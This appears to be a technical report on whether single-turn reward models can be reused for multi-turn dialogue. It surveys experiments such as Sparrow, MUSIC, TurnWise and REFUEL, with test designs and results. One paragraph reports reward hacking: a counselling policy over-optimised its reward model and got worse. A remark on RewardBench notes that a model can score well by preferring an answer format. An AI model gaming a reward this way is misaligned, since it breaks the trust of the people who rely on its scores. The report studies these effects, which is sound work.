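Other experiments measure the outcome differently. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) compares single-turn with conversation-level feedback, but its preferences come from a language model and its results are for trained policies. *MUSIC* adds multi-turn pairs to a reward model's training data, then measures the model's accuracy on single-turn comparisons and its usefulness for best-of-n in conversations. It is therefore unknown how much accuracy a reward model loses when a developer reuses it for text dialogue.

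### Testing accuracy by turn

A team could take conversations between users and the policy it plans to train, and stop some at the first turn and others at, say, the second, fourth and eighth. The policy would generate two replies at each stopping point, and annotators would read the history, choose the better reply and mark how much better it was. The team would then score both replies with the reward model and calculate the model's accuracy separately for each turn.

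Lower accuracy at later turns would not by itself show that the reward model is at fault. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how language models support people in crisis, reports an average score of 0.742 on single-turn tasks and 0.685 on multi-turn ones. It does not attribute the gap to conversations getting worse over time, because the multi-turn tasks may have been harder and their marking criteria stricter.

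A change in the share of near-ties could have the same effect in a reward-model test. Meta's helpfulness model was right on 80.7% of "significantly better" pairs and 60.9% of "slightly better" ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, its accuracy would be 70.8%. If only a quarter of the pairs at a later turn were "significantly better", its accuracy would fall to 65.9%, even if it judged each kind as well as before. The team should therefore compare accuracy across turns using pairs with the same strength of preference.

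The team should also check that annotators agree on their labels for each turn. *DistressBench* reports an attempt to track quality turn by turn but withdraws it because clinicians' labels for individual turns had a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.03, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The clinicians' ratings of the final turn in the same conversations reached 0.64. A small pilot with two or more annotators per comparison would reveal this problem before the team paid for thousands of labels.

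The team could separate the effect of turns from that of length by rewriting some conversations as a single message with the same information. *TurnWise* tests policies in a similar way, comparing a model's reply in a conversation with its reply to an equivalent single-turn prompt. To test a reward model, the team would keep the two candidate replies the same and change only the format of the history. In cases where annotators prefer the same reply in both formats, a difference in the reward model's accuracy would suggest that the format caused it.

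### How many comparisons the test needs

Suppose the team wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 70% at the first turn to 65% at a later one. It accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The usual formula for the number of comparisons in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.21 + 0.2275)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}370,$$

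where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two accuracies, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% requirements. A comparison of two turns therefore needs about 2,740 judgements, and four turns with 1,370 each need about 5,480. A fall from 70% to 60% would need only about 350 per group. With 150 per group, the number of items in each of the length bands in *LongRM*, a team could reliably detect a fall from 70% only if it were about 15 points or more.

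The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. Ten comparisons from one conversation share most of their history, so they provide less information than ten from different conversations. The team should therefore draw comparisons from as many conversations as possible.

### Removing, swapping and editing the history

A second set of tests could show whether the reward model uses the conversation history. The simplest is to score the same replies again with only the latest user message as context. If accuracy barely changes, the model may be ignoring the history, or the better reply may be clear without it. Annotators could also judge the replies without the history to help distinguish these explanations. The most informative comparisons are those where the annotators' preference changes when the history is removed.

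Replacing a conversation's history with one from another conversation can affect a reward model's scores differently from removing it. In tests on maths problems, *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that removing the question made little difference to best-of-n results, while matching solutions with the wrong questions caused the largest drop. Testing only removal might therefore have suggested that the question had little effect on the scores. A drop after a swap does not prove good judgement, since a reward model could detect that a reply and a history are about different things without identifying which of two relevant replies is better.

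The swap test can follow *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), which rescores each response under its own prompt, a generic instruction, wrong prompts and three paraphrases, and reports how far the score drops under the wrong prompts. In dialogue, a team should also look at the difference between the two replies' scores, because a swapped history can raise or lower both by the same amount without changing which reply scores higher.

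A more demanding test would change only the detail that determines which reply is better. In the peanut example, a second version of the first message could say that the son loves peanuts and has no allergies, which would make the peanut noodles the better reply. A reward model that ignored the first message would rank the two recipes the same way both times and be right once, so its accuracy over many such pairs would be 50%, however well it judged recipes in general.

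Testing the reward model with the history removed or edited takes fewer human judgements than the test by turn, provided annotators' choices stay the same, because the model scores the same comparisons twice. Suppose removing the history changes 12% of the model's choices from right to wrong and 7% from wrong to right, so its accuracy falls by five percentage points. Detecting this fall with the same error rates would take about 590 comparisons, or more if more choices changed in both directions.

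### Accuracy across different histories

None of these tests measures whether scores are comparable between dialogue histories. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran the equivalent test for single-turn prompts. They used six reward models to score 1,512 responses to 378 prompts, kept the top-scoring 30% from the whole pool, and checked the helpfulness ratings people had given those responses on a scale from 0 to 4. The selected responses averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

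They then subtracted from each response's score the average score of other responses to the same prompt. This kept the order of responses within each prompt, but the average rating of the selected set fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Three of the six were trained on pairwise comparisons, with a loss that doesn't change when a constant is added to every score for a prompt. Even so, their scores carried useful information about which prompts had better responses. All the prompts in this test were single instructions, so a developer can't assume that a reused reward model's scores are also informative across conversation histories.

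## What comparisons drawn from dialogue add

A developer who retrains a reward model for dialogue has to choose what annotators will compare. Annotators can compare two replies to the same conversation history, as OpenAI's trainers did for ChatGPT, or two conversations that differ in several replies. Most human comparisons are of single replies. The main experiment comparing whole text conversations used conversations that a language model wrote and no human judgements.

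### Old and new comparisons in Sparrow

DeepMind trained Sparrow, a chatbot that can search the web before it answers. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), raters read an unfinished dialogue and picked the best of several possible next messages, and the dialogue continued from the message they picked. A language model wrote both sides, and raters judged the user's messages as well as Sparrow's, so some comparisons are about what a user should ask next.

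DeepMind already had comparisons from GopherCite, a system that answers a single question and supports the answer with a quotation from a web page. Glaese and colleagues added these to the new data:

| Source | Options in each comparison | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow dialogues | 2, without web evidence | 6,094 |
| Sparrow dialogues | 2, evidence optional | 5,083 |
| Sparrow dialogues | 3, evidence optional | 6,034 |
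| Sparrow dialogues | 4, evidence optional | 32,405 |
| Sparrow dialogues | 5, evidence optional | 245 |
| GopherCite | 2, both with evidence | 23,412 |

GopherCite supplied 32% of the comparisons but 16% of the training pairs. Glaese and colleagues paired the chosen reply with each rejected reply, so a choice among four options produced three pairs. The dialogues produced 121,440 pairs this way.

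DeepMind reused the old GopherCite comparisons but trained new reward models, starting from Chinchilla, its 70-billion-parameter language model. It trained two preference reward models, one on all the comparisons and one only on replies without evidence, because two worked better than one. All the GopherCite answers came with evidence, so they could have affected only the first model. It is unknown whether they helped. The main evaluations of Sparrow against its baselines vary the training method, the rules and the use of search, but not the mix of comparisons used for training.

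Glaese and colleagues also found a cheap way to make the reward model use the history. To each pair they added a distractor, a reply taken at random from elsewhere in the data, and trained the reward model to make the preferred reply the most probable choice of the three:

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_b} + e^{r_o} + e^{r_d}},$$

where *b* is the preferred reply, *o* the other reply and *d* the distractor. A distractor may be an excellent reply to the question it originally answered, and a reward model that ignored the history would often score it as highly as the preferred one. But the latest user message is usually enough to expose a reply on another subject. Distractors would do little for the peanut example, where both recipes suit the latest message and only one suits the first.

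Sparrow's raters could also mark every option in a comparison as bad. The training loss then treated the comparison as if it included another option with a score of 0, which pushed the real options' scores below 0. These ratings give some evidence about the constant that ordinary last-reply comparisons leave undetermined, because a history with only bad replies should get lower scores than a history with good ones. Another term in the loss weakened this effect by pulling the sum of the scores in every comparison toward 0. Sparrow had little need for scores that were comparable across histories, since each episode of its reinforcement learning consisted of one message.

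The labels were noisy. Raters agreed on the best of three replies 67% of the time, where guessing would give about 33%.

### A recent set with human labels

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released a much more carefully labelled set from NVIDIA. It contains 40,476 comparisons of last replies, built on prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. Seventeen language models wrote the replies, and the two replies in each pair came from different models.

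| Subset | Comparisons | Turns of context, mean (standard deviation) | Characters of context, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 3.2 (3.7) | 2,545 |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 3.6 (4.2) | 2,588 |
| Code | 8,857 | 3.7 (3.8) | 3,343 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 4.0 (5.1) | 2,110 |
| All | 40,476 | 3.5 (4.1) | 2,638 |

Contexts average 3.5 turns, but their lengths vary widely, with a standard deviation of 4.1. If a lone prompt counts as one turn, some contexts must run past ten turns, and short contexts must far outnumber these. A developer who wants a reward model for long conversations would need to check how many comparisons the set has at each length.

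Such data takes a lot of labour to collect. Between three and five people judged each pair and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice, so the released comparisons represent at least 121,000 judgements. Wang and colleagues then kept the three judgements that agreed most and dropped pairs on which even these differed widely. They report very high agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, but this figure partly reflects the filtering and can't be compared with Sparrow's 67%.

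The conversations can also be incoherent. To keep ChatGPT's text out of the dataset, Wang and colleagues replaced the chatbot's earlier replies with new ones from their own models but left the user's messages unchanged. If a user complained that a script had no error handling and the replacement script has it, the complaint no longer makes sense, and annotators have to choose between two replies to a muddled exchange. The mismatch is worst where the user reacts to what the chatbot wrote, which is where a conversation differs most from a series of separate questions.

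NVIDIA tested the resulting reward models by using them to train policies from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The reward model trained on the three English subsets raised the policy's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn tasks, from 8.29 to 9.24. The one trained on the multilingual subset raised it only to 8.81, even though that subset has the most turns per context and its reward model scored higher on RM-Bench, a reward model benchmark. This shows that a developer can't choose a dataset by its average number of turns, but it doesn't show that extra turns are useless, because the two runs also used different prompts.

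Training for too long against a reward model can make a policy worse even when the reward model learned from expert labels. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, the policy over-optimised a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, and the policy's score on a separate counselling benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 by the end of training.

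### Adding conversations to Olmo 3's preference data

Neither Sparrow nor NVIDIA's work isolates the effect of dialogue data. *TurnWise* comes closer, by training the same policy with and without multi-turn pairs.

Its benchmark takes requests from AlpacaEval, a set of single chat prompts, and puts each at the end of a synthetic conversation with up to seven earlier user messages on related topics. GPT-4 writes the earlier replies, so every policy gets the same history and writes only the last reply. GPT-4.1 then compares this reply with an answer to the same request asked on its own. That answer comes from GPT-4 in the absolute measure and from the policy being tested in the self measure, where a score below 50 means that the policy does worse with the earlier conversation than without it.

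The researchers made training data in a similar way. They took a prompt from Olmo 3's existing chat data and had GPT-4.1 write earlier user messages, either paraphrases of the prompt, as if the user wanted another attempt, or related questions. The original prompt stayed at the end, so an existing pair of replies could be reused with the new conversation history. In most runs they mixed these conversations with "self-talk", in which a language model plays the user as the conversation unfolds.

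In the new pairs, the preferred reply came from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model, and nobody compared the two. The models were either GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo or the 32-billion-parameter and 0.6-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3. This method, called delta learning, is based on the idea that the usefulness of preference data depends mainly on the gap in quality between the two replies and much less on how good either one is (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

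The table shows results for Olmo 3 7B after DPO. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions and MMLU tests knowledge, both in a single turn.

| Added to the single-turn preference data | Absolute | Self | AlpacaEval | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4 | 35.0 | 42.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| 10,000 conversations, cut to one turn | 38.6 | 38.9 | 50.1 | 83.4 | 68.0 |
| 10,000 conversations, full length | 38.7 | 40.9 | 44.9 | 83.2 | 68.1 |
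| 20,000 conversations, full length | 43.4 | 44.2 | 44.7 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

With 20,000 conversations, the absolute score rose by 6.0 points and the self score by 9.2, while single-turn results barely changed. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the supervised model on 10,000 of the conversations as demonstrations, its self score rose from 30.1 to 42.9, but IFEval fell from 81.3 to 76.7 and MMLU from 66.7 to 61.4. They suggest that the quality of the model that wrote the data matters more for fine-tuning than for preference training.

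Conversations cut to one turn are the important control because they add chat data from the same source without the extra turns. With them, the score on the absolute measure was 38.6, against 38.7 with full conversations. On the self measure, they account for 3.9 of the 5.9 points gained. The gap between the absolute score and AlpacaEval was smaller with full conversations, but only because the policy trained on the cut ones was much better at single prompts. So at 10,000 conversations, most of the improvement could have come from more chat data of any kind.

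The 20,000-conversation run is stronger evidence for multi-turn data, but it has no matching control with the conversations cut to one turn. The researchers also evaluated each model only once, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

Even the larger gain covers only part of what dialogue requires. Every final request in the benchmark makes sense on its own, so the benchmark doesn't test requests like "make it shorter" or a request for a recipe that has to respect an allergy mentioned earlier. The scores measure how well a policy answers an ordinary request after a related conversation. GPT-4.1 also wrote some of the preferred replies and then judged the results, and Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 is known to favour its own answers and those of models trained to answer like it. This could inflate the gain over the original policy, but not the difference between cut and full conversations,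 because both have the same writers and judge.

Labelling preference pairs by which model wrote each response may also not work reliably. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), pairs from the same two Qwen 3 models used in *TurnWise* raised Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct's average on seven single-turn benchmarks by only 0.17 points, compared with 3.18 for a mixed preference set. *TurnWise* also used a second pair of models and measured something else, so the two results are compatible. But a developer who copies the method with one convenient pair of models may see much less benefit.

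The concern is greater for a reward model because it could predict most of these labels from the replies alone. A 32-billion-parameter model usually writes better than a 0.6-billion-parameter one, whatever the conversation is about. The reward model would then learn little about using the conversation history.

These runs compare policies trained with DPO on two sets of preference data. DPO has no separate reward model, so the runs can't show that reusing one would have failed. Nobody scored the replies in these conversations with a reward model trained on the single-turn set, so we don't know how well it would have ranked them. The result does support collecting dialogue data.

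### What a judgement costs and what people notice

Comparisons of only the last reply can't show how a reply, such as a clarifying question, affects the rest of the conversation. Annotators who compare whole conversations can see what happened next. *MUSIC* describes collecting these judgements from people as prohibitively expensive and more demanding than single-turn annotation.

An older experiment suggests that each judgement need not take much longer. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, used crowdworkers to rank four chatbots. In the first method, a worker chatted with two chatbots at once and chose between their replies after every message. In the second, a worker read two finished conversations and chose the speaker they would rather talk to. The first method took 5.73 hours for an average of 231 judgements, or about 1.5 minutes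 each. The second took 6.03 hours for 324 judgements, or about 1.1 minutes each.

These were light conversations with six messages from each side, and the workers in the first method had to write their own messages. Answers from a current assistant are much longer. In NVIDIA's dataset, an annotator reads an average of 2,638 characters of context and two replies of 1,695 characters each, or about 6,000 characters in all. Reading two entirely separate conversations of that size would mean reading about 8,700 characters, or 44% more. That is a substantial increase, but still practical at least until conversations become much longer.

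The larger cost is in what each judgement reveals. Six choices made during a conversation identify six better replies, whereas one choice between two conversations gives a single verdict on twelve. Suppose a reward model scores a conversation by adding up the scores of its replies, and let *R_w* and *R_l* be the totals for the winner and the loser. For every reply in the losing conversation, the slope of the Bradley-Terry loss is the same:

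$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(h_t, y_t)} = 1 - \sigma(R_w - R_l).$$

If a conversation loses a comparison because of one bad reply out of six, training lowers the scores of the five good replies just as much. Good replies also appear in winning conversations, so these errors tend to average out, but only with more data. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues got better predictions from last-reply training.

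Smith and colleagues also found that the two methods detect different faults. The table shows how often the expected winner won when workers said which chatbot they preferred. For the reply-by-reply method, a chatbot won a conversation if workers chose more of its replies than the other chatbot's, not counting the opening reply.

| Expected winner | Expected loser | Reply by reply | Whole conversations |
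|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on dialogue | Not fine-tuned on dialogue | 93% | 70% |
| Longer replies | Shorter replies | 74% | 77% |
| 2.7 billion parameters | 90 million parameters | 49% | 56% |

The chatbot without dialogue training often wrote replies that did not fit what came before. Workers in the middle of a conversation noticed this at once, while those reading a finished transcript often missed it. Comparing whole conversations worked slightly better when the difference between the chatbots was subtle or built up over several replies. With only three pairs of chatbots, these results are suggestive at best, but they fit the idea that last-reply comparisons are the better way to teach a reward model whether a reply suits the conversation so far.

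A comparison's place in the conversation also matters. In the reply-by-reply method, the larger fine-tuned chatbot's win rate was closer to 50% in the first turn or two, perhaps because these are mostly greetings. A developer with a limited budget should probably spend little of it on comparing opening turns.

Whole-conversation judgements may also give too little weight to early replies. In a separate part of the experiment, workers rated each reply and then the whole conversation, and the final rating was more closely related to their ratings of later replies. Smith and colleagues interpret this as a possible recency bias. If annotators mostly remember how a conversation ended, they will credit a clarifying question at the start only when its benefits are still visible at the end.

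### Building pairs of conversations without annotators

*MUSIC* removes the human cost by making one conversation in each pair worse on purpose. Its starting point is the mostly single-turn Skywork preference dataset. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Take a conversation of at most five turns from the dataset, cut it after a randomly chosen turn, and make two copies of what is left.
2. Have Gemini 1.5 Pro play the user and write the next message in each copy.
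3. In the first copy, have Gemini 1.5 Pro play the assistant and answer the message normally.
4. In the second copy, have it invent a request that is closely related to the user's message but not the same, and write a good answer to the invented request.
5. Add the user's real message and the reply to each copy, and throw the invented request away.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until each copy has gained five turns, then label the first conversation as better.

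Suppose the user asks how to repot an orchid. In the second copy, the model might change the question to how often to water an orchid and write an excellent answer to that. A reader would then see a user who asked about repotting and got advice on watering. The next user message follows from that exchange, so the two conversations can diverge in what the user asks as well as in how the assistant answers.

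Pairs made this way are better training material for a reward model than pairs labelled by who wrote each reply, because both replies come from the same model and the rejected ones are well written. The reward model has to compare each reply with the message before it to detect the flaw, but it rarely has to use anything earlier. The contrast prompt changes the latest request, so the flaw is visible within a single turn, even though it recurs in all five. Producing replies that forget an allergy, break a promise about a novel's ending or repeat an earlier error would take a different prompt, one that asks for a reply that conflicts with something earlier in the conversation.

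The user's messages may also reveal which conversation is better. For example, a simulated user who has just received watering advice may reply that they had asked about something else. A reward model could then learn that conversations with complaints are bad. This is often true and would help it judge finished conversations, but it would not help it choose the next reply, because the user has not yet reacted to that reply.

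The researchers dropped conversations of more than 2,048 tokens, which limits the data further. A conversation that starts with one turn and adds five new ones has six turns, or twelve messages, so it was kept only if its messages averaged about 170 tokens or fewer, well short of a typical long answer.

### Testing the reward model with synthetic conversations

The researchers trained two reward models from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, one on about 73,000 pairs from Skywork and the other on the same pairs plus about 31,000 synthetic ones. They then used each reward model to steer conversations by best-of-n. Gemini 1.5 Pro again played the user, starting from 1,000 opening prompts, and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct played the assistant. At each of three turns, the assistant generated two, four or eight replies, and the conversation continued from the one the reward model scored highest. Gemini 1.5 Pro then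 compared the finished conversations, judging each pair in both orders.

The evaluator preferred the conversations steered by the reward model trained with the synthetic pairs, on both sets of opening prompts, and its preference generally grew with the number of candidate replies. Selecting replies with either reward model gave much better conversations than having the assistant write a single most-likely reply each turn. The baseline reward model, trained mostly on single-turn pairs, was therefore already useful in dialogue, which modestly favours reuse.

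Accuracy on RewardBench, a mostly single-turn test of reward models, rose as well:

| Training pairs | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 85.7 | 91.9 | 83.8 | 88.4 | 78.6 |
| Skywork and synthetic conversations | 87.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 | 89.7 | 82.5 |

Here, dialogue data did not make the reward model worse at single instructions, which a developer might have worried about. The rise in the overall score is harder to interpret. That score is the average of the four categories, and Reasoning accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gain, while Chat fell slightly. *MUSIC* suggests that coherent conversations may help a reward model judge chains of reasoning. But Wang and colleagues point out that the right and wrong answers in RewardBench's maths problems follow different formats, so a reward model can score well by preferring one format.

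The two reward models also differed in how often their training data repeated. Each trained for 2,500 steps with 64 examples per step, or 160,000 examples if each is one pair. The baseline would then have gone through its 73,000 pairs about 2.2 times, and the other model through its 104,000 about 1.5 times. InstructGPT's developers found that reward models overfit quickly when comparisons repeat, so some of the improvement may come just from having more distinct pairs. Adding 31,000 new single-turn pairs, or 31,000 pairs that differ only in the last reply, would have tested this.

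The conversation result also depends on a single model family, because Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the synthetic conversations, played the user in the test and judged the outcome. A reward model trained on Gemini's standard for a good reply could be expected to select replies that Gemini would rate highly, whether or not people would agree. No human labelled the synthetic pairs or judged the final conversations, and the researchers list this reliance on language models among the study's limitations. The RewardBench figures do not have this problem, because Gemini did not judge them, but they provide little evidence about dialogue.

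The baseline is not a purely single-turn reward model either, because Skywork's data already included some multi-turn pairs. The experiment therefore measures what whole-conversation pairs add to a reward model already trained on a little dialogue. The effect on a model trained on none could be larger, because it has more to learn, or smaller, if a reward model needs some ordinary last-reply comparisons before it can learn from pairs that differ in every turn.

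### Conversations with their own mistakes

Deliberate mistakes are easy to label but may not be the ones a policy makes. For a benchmark of agents that use software tools over several turns, *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) instead runs the same task many times with different models, system prompts and random seeds, which produces both good attempts and natural errors. It then pairs whole attempts and marks the better one by criteria such as how well the agent planned or recovered from a failure.

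A developer could do the same for dialogue by sampling several complete conversations from the policy it plans to train, all with the same opening message, and asking people which went best. The mistakes in these conversations would be the policy's own, including failures to use something the user wrote much earlier. The user's side is harder to produce, because a real person who repeats a conversation learns from the earlier attempts. The developer would need either a different person each time or a simulated user, and a simulated user would bring back some of the artificiality.

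Such comparisons should also help settle the undetermined constants, which had no effect on the best-of-n test in *MUSIC*. Researchers can test whether they do by having the reward model rank finished conversations and checking its ranking against people's.

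## Rewarding the next reply or the whole conversation

New comparisons can make a reward model's scores more accurate, but the developer still has to decide which score the policy should maximise. This is usually the score of the next reply. A policy trained this way can do poorly over a whole conversation even if the reward model scores every reply perfectly, because each reply also affects what the user says next and how useful later replies can be.

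### The value of a reply

In the earlier example, a user pastes in two scripts and asks the policy to fix "it". Suppose the history doesn't show which script the user means, and each is equally likely. A reply scores 1 if it repairs the right script and 0 if it repairs the wrong one, so a guess averages 0.5. A clarifying question scores 0.1 because it is sensible but repairs nothing. A policy trained on exactly these scores will learn to guess instead of asking.

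We can also score the next turn. If the policy asks the question, the user names the script and the policy repairs it, which scores 1. After a correct guess, the user leaves satisfied. After a wrong guess, half of the users give up, and the other half point out the mistake and get the right repair. A quarter of guesses therefore lead to a second reply that scores 1.

| First reply | Score now | Expected score of the next reply | Value |
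|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Clarifying question | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The last column is the value of each reply. In reinforcement learning, the function that gives this value is the Q-function:

$$Q^{\pi}(h_t, y_t) = r(h_t, y_t) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} r(h_k, y_k)\right].$$

Here *r* is the immediate reward, and the expectation averages over the messages the user might send and the later replies the policy π would write. Many methods multiply each later reward by a discount factor slightly below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more.

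The value of a reply depends on the policy that will write the rest of the conversation. Suppose the policy ignores what the user says about the scripts and picks one at random each time. The question is then worth 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 and the guess 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625, so guessing is slightly better. Asking is better only if the policy can use the answer, so value estimates made before training can go out of date as the policy changes.

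### Feedback on replies and on whole conversations

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* tested whether feedback on whole conversations trains a better policy than feedback on single replies. The researchers expected it to, because annotators who compare single replies can't see how a clarifying question affects the rest of the conversation.

In the Education Dialogue environment, a teacher explains a topic such as photosynthesis or the French Revolution to a student. The student prefers to learn in a particular way, for example by discussion or hands-on activities, and the teacher does not know this preference at the start. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote sample conversations, and the researchers fine-tuned small T5 models on them to play the two roles, with the teacher model as the policy.

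They compared several ways of training the teacher:

- Single-turn-reward shows a judge two replies to the same history and asks which will lead to the better interaction.
- Single-turn-value continues the conversation from each of the two replies to its end, and the judge compares the finished conversations.
- Multi-turn RLHF fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to comparisons of whole conversations. The policy receives a score only at the end, and a value function works out how much each earlier reply contributed.
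- Multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO) has no reward model. A preference model reads two finished conversations and predicts which one the judge would choose, and the policy learns to win against its own current version. A variant, MTPO-τ, plays against a mixture of the current policy and the starting model.

The main comparison used 1,000 conversations per pairing. The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred the method named first. The single-turn method is single-turn-reward.

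| Pairing | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn RLHF over the supervised model | 79.4% | 70.5% |
| Multi-turn RLHF over the supervised model | 83.6% | 89.9% |
| Multi-turn RLHF over single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO-τ over single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO-τ over multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

The 95.1% figure is slightly uncertain because the paper gives 6.9% for the same pairing in reverse, and the two should add up to 100%.

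The third row matters most to a developer choosing between kinds of comparison, because both methods in it train a Bradley-Terry reward model. Whole-conversation comparisons had a small advantage for the smaller policy and a large one for the bigger policy. At both sizes, policies trained on single-turn comparisons still easily beat the supervised model they started from.

In a separate evaluation with 1,600 conversations per comparison and a smaller judge, Flan-T5 XL, single-turn-value won only 48.5% of the time against single-turn-reward. It should have done better, because it lets the judge see what each reply leads to, which should have fixed the problem with clarifying questions. Multi-turn RLHF beat the two methods 59.2% and 60.1% of the time. The researchers suggest that estimates of value become biased as the policy changes during training. If that is right, a developer who collects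 comparisons with their continuations once, before training, will get less from them than the two-script example implies.

Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences for training and judged the main comparison, following a written standard that favours clear, enthusiastic teaching and active students. No human preferences went into these results, and the researchers say the goal in this environment is to match Gemini Ultra's preferences, not a human rater's. The experiment shows that a policy can learn a conversation-level standard better from conversation-level feedback, but not how well people would supply such feedback.

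Another of their tests, on a simulated car sale, measured how much worse a policy does when it is trained on a learned reward model instead of the true reward. Policies trained on the sale price itself averaged 58.4. Those trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons of whole conversations averaged 53.2, even though the comparisons were generated from the same prices using the Bradley-Terry formula. Comparing whole conversations therefore did not guarantee an accurate reward model, even under these favourable conditions.

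### Whose histories the policy trains on

A policy can also train on conversation histories that differ from those it sees in use. Developers often take dialogues from an existing dataset, treat everything before the last reply as a long prompt, and train the policy on the last reply alone. Another model wrote the assistant's earlier replies in those dialogues, but in use the policy has to continue from its own replies, mistakes included. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan et al., 2024) calls this covariate shift. A better reward model would not remove it, because the shift is in the conversations the policy sees.

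Their method, REFUEL, addresses the histories and the later turns together. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The current policy talks with a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. The policy writes two different replies at that point and continues each conversation to its end.
3. A reward model scores the two finished conversations.
4. Training adjusts the policy so that its preference between the two replies reflects the difference in those scores.

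For replies *y* and *y′* to the same history *h*, whose finished conversations score *R* and *R′*, the loss is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid h)}{\pi_t(y \mid h)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y' \mid h)}{\pi_t(y' \mid h)}\right] - \left[R - R'\right]\right)^2,$$

where π_t is the policy at the start of the round and η sets the size of the step. A single pair of conversations gives a noisy estimate of how much better one reply is, but a squared loss is lowest at the average, so over many pairs the policy learns the difference in value. In the script example, the conversation with the question scores 0.1 more than the one with the guess in three-quarters of cases and 1.1 more in the rest. The average is 0.35, exactly the gap between the two values. With η = 1, one round would ideally multiply the odds of asking, relative to guessing, by about 1.4. REFUEL needs no separate network to estimate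 values.

Gao and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-it, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to simulate the user for up to five turns. GPT-4 compared each trained policy's conversations with those of the starting model. REFUEL extends REBEL, a single-turn method that uses the same kind of regression, so the results roughly separate the effect of the conversation histories from the effect of training on later consequences. The figures are win rates in per cent.

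| Method | Source of histories | Replies trained | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL | Dataset | Last only | 60.0 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| REBEL | Current policy | Last only | 55.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REBEL | Dataset | Any turn | 58.3 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, two rounds | Current policy | Any turn | 55.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

Using the policy's own histories and training on replies at any turn, with the rest of the conversation included in the score, each added about 2.7 points to the average. The policy trained only on its own last replies to dataset histories had the best opening replies but fell below the starting model by the fourth turn. Each single-turn win rate comes from 500 conversations and has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the overall pattern is stronger evidence than any one difference.

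A second experiment fixed the user's questions in advance, using real questions from datasets. REFUEL again did best, winning 82.8% of comparisons on Anthropic's dialogues, compared with 80.2% for the best version of REBEL. On UltraInteract, a set of reasoning tasks, the figures were 79.6% and 73.4%. The version of REBEL trained at any turn on dataset histories had done well with a simulated user, but it won only 34.4% on UltraInteract, so training on later consequences did not reliably improve results by itself.

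Gao and colleagues used two existing reward models, ArmoRM with the simulated user and FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 with the fixed questions. GPT-4, which was not used in training, preferred the resulting conversations, so the existing reward models carried enough information to improve a policy over several turns. Whether this counts as successful reuse of a single-turn reward model depends on how much dialogue the two models had learned from. The experiments did not vary that amount or include a retrained reward model, but they do support reusing an existing reward model to score finished conversations.

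The reward-model scores still did not fully predict GPT-4's preferences. On UltraInteract, the version of REBEL trained on the policy's own last replies to histories from the dataset had the highest average score, 0.93, and won 70.4% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4. REFUEL had a lower average score, 0.87, but won 79.6%.

### A value model in place of the reward model

In *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative PPO*, Jiang, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) show how developers can keep software built for ordinary RLHF instead of replacing it with a new training method. Their motivating example is an assistant at Meta that suggests replies to a business's staff while they chat with a customer. The reward is 1 if the customer does what the business hoped, such as making a purchase, and 0 otherwise. Most replies receive no immediate reward, so a policy trained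 on immediate reward would have little to learn from.

In each round of the method, the developer deploys the policy, records its conversations and labels each reply with the total discounted reward that followed it. The developer then trains a model to predict these labels from the conversation history and the reply. This model has the same inputs and output format as a reward model, but it estimates the Q-function. Finally, the developer runs single-turn PPO with this model in place of the reward model and starts the next round with the new policy.

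A theorem explains why training on single replies is now enough. Suppose that after every history the new policy π′ chooses replies that are at least as valuable on average, by the old policy's Q-function, as those of the old policy π:

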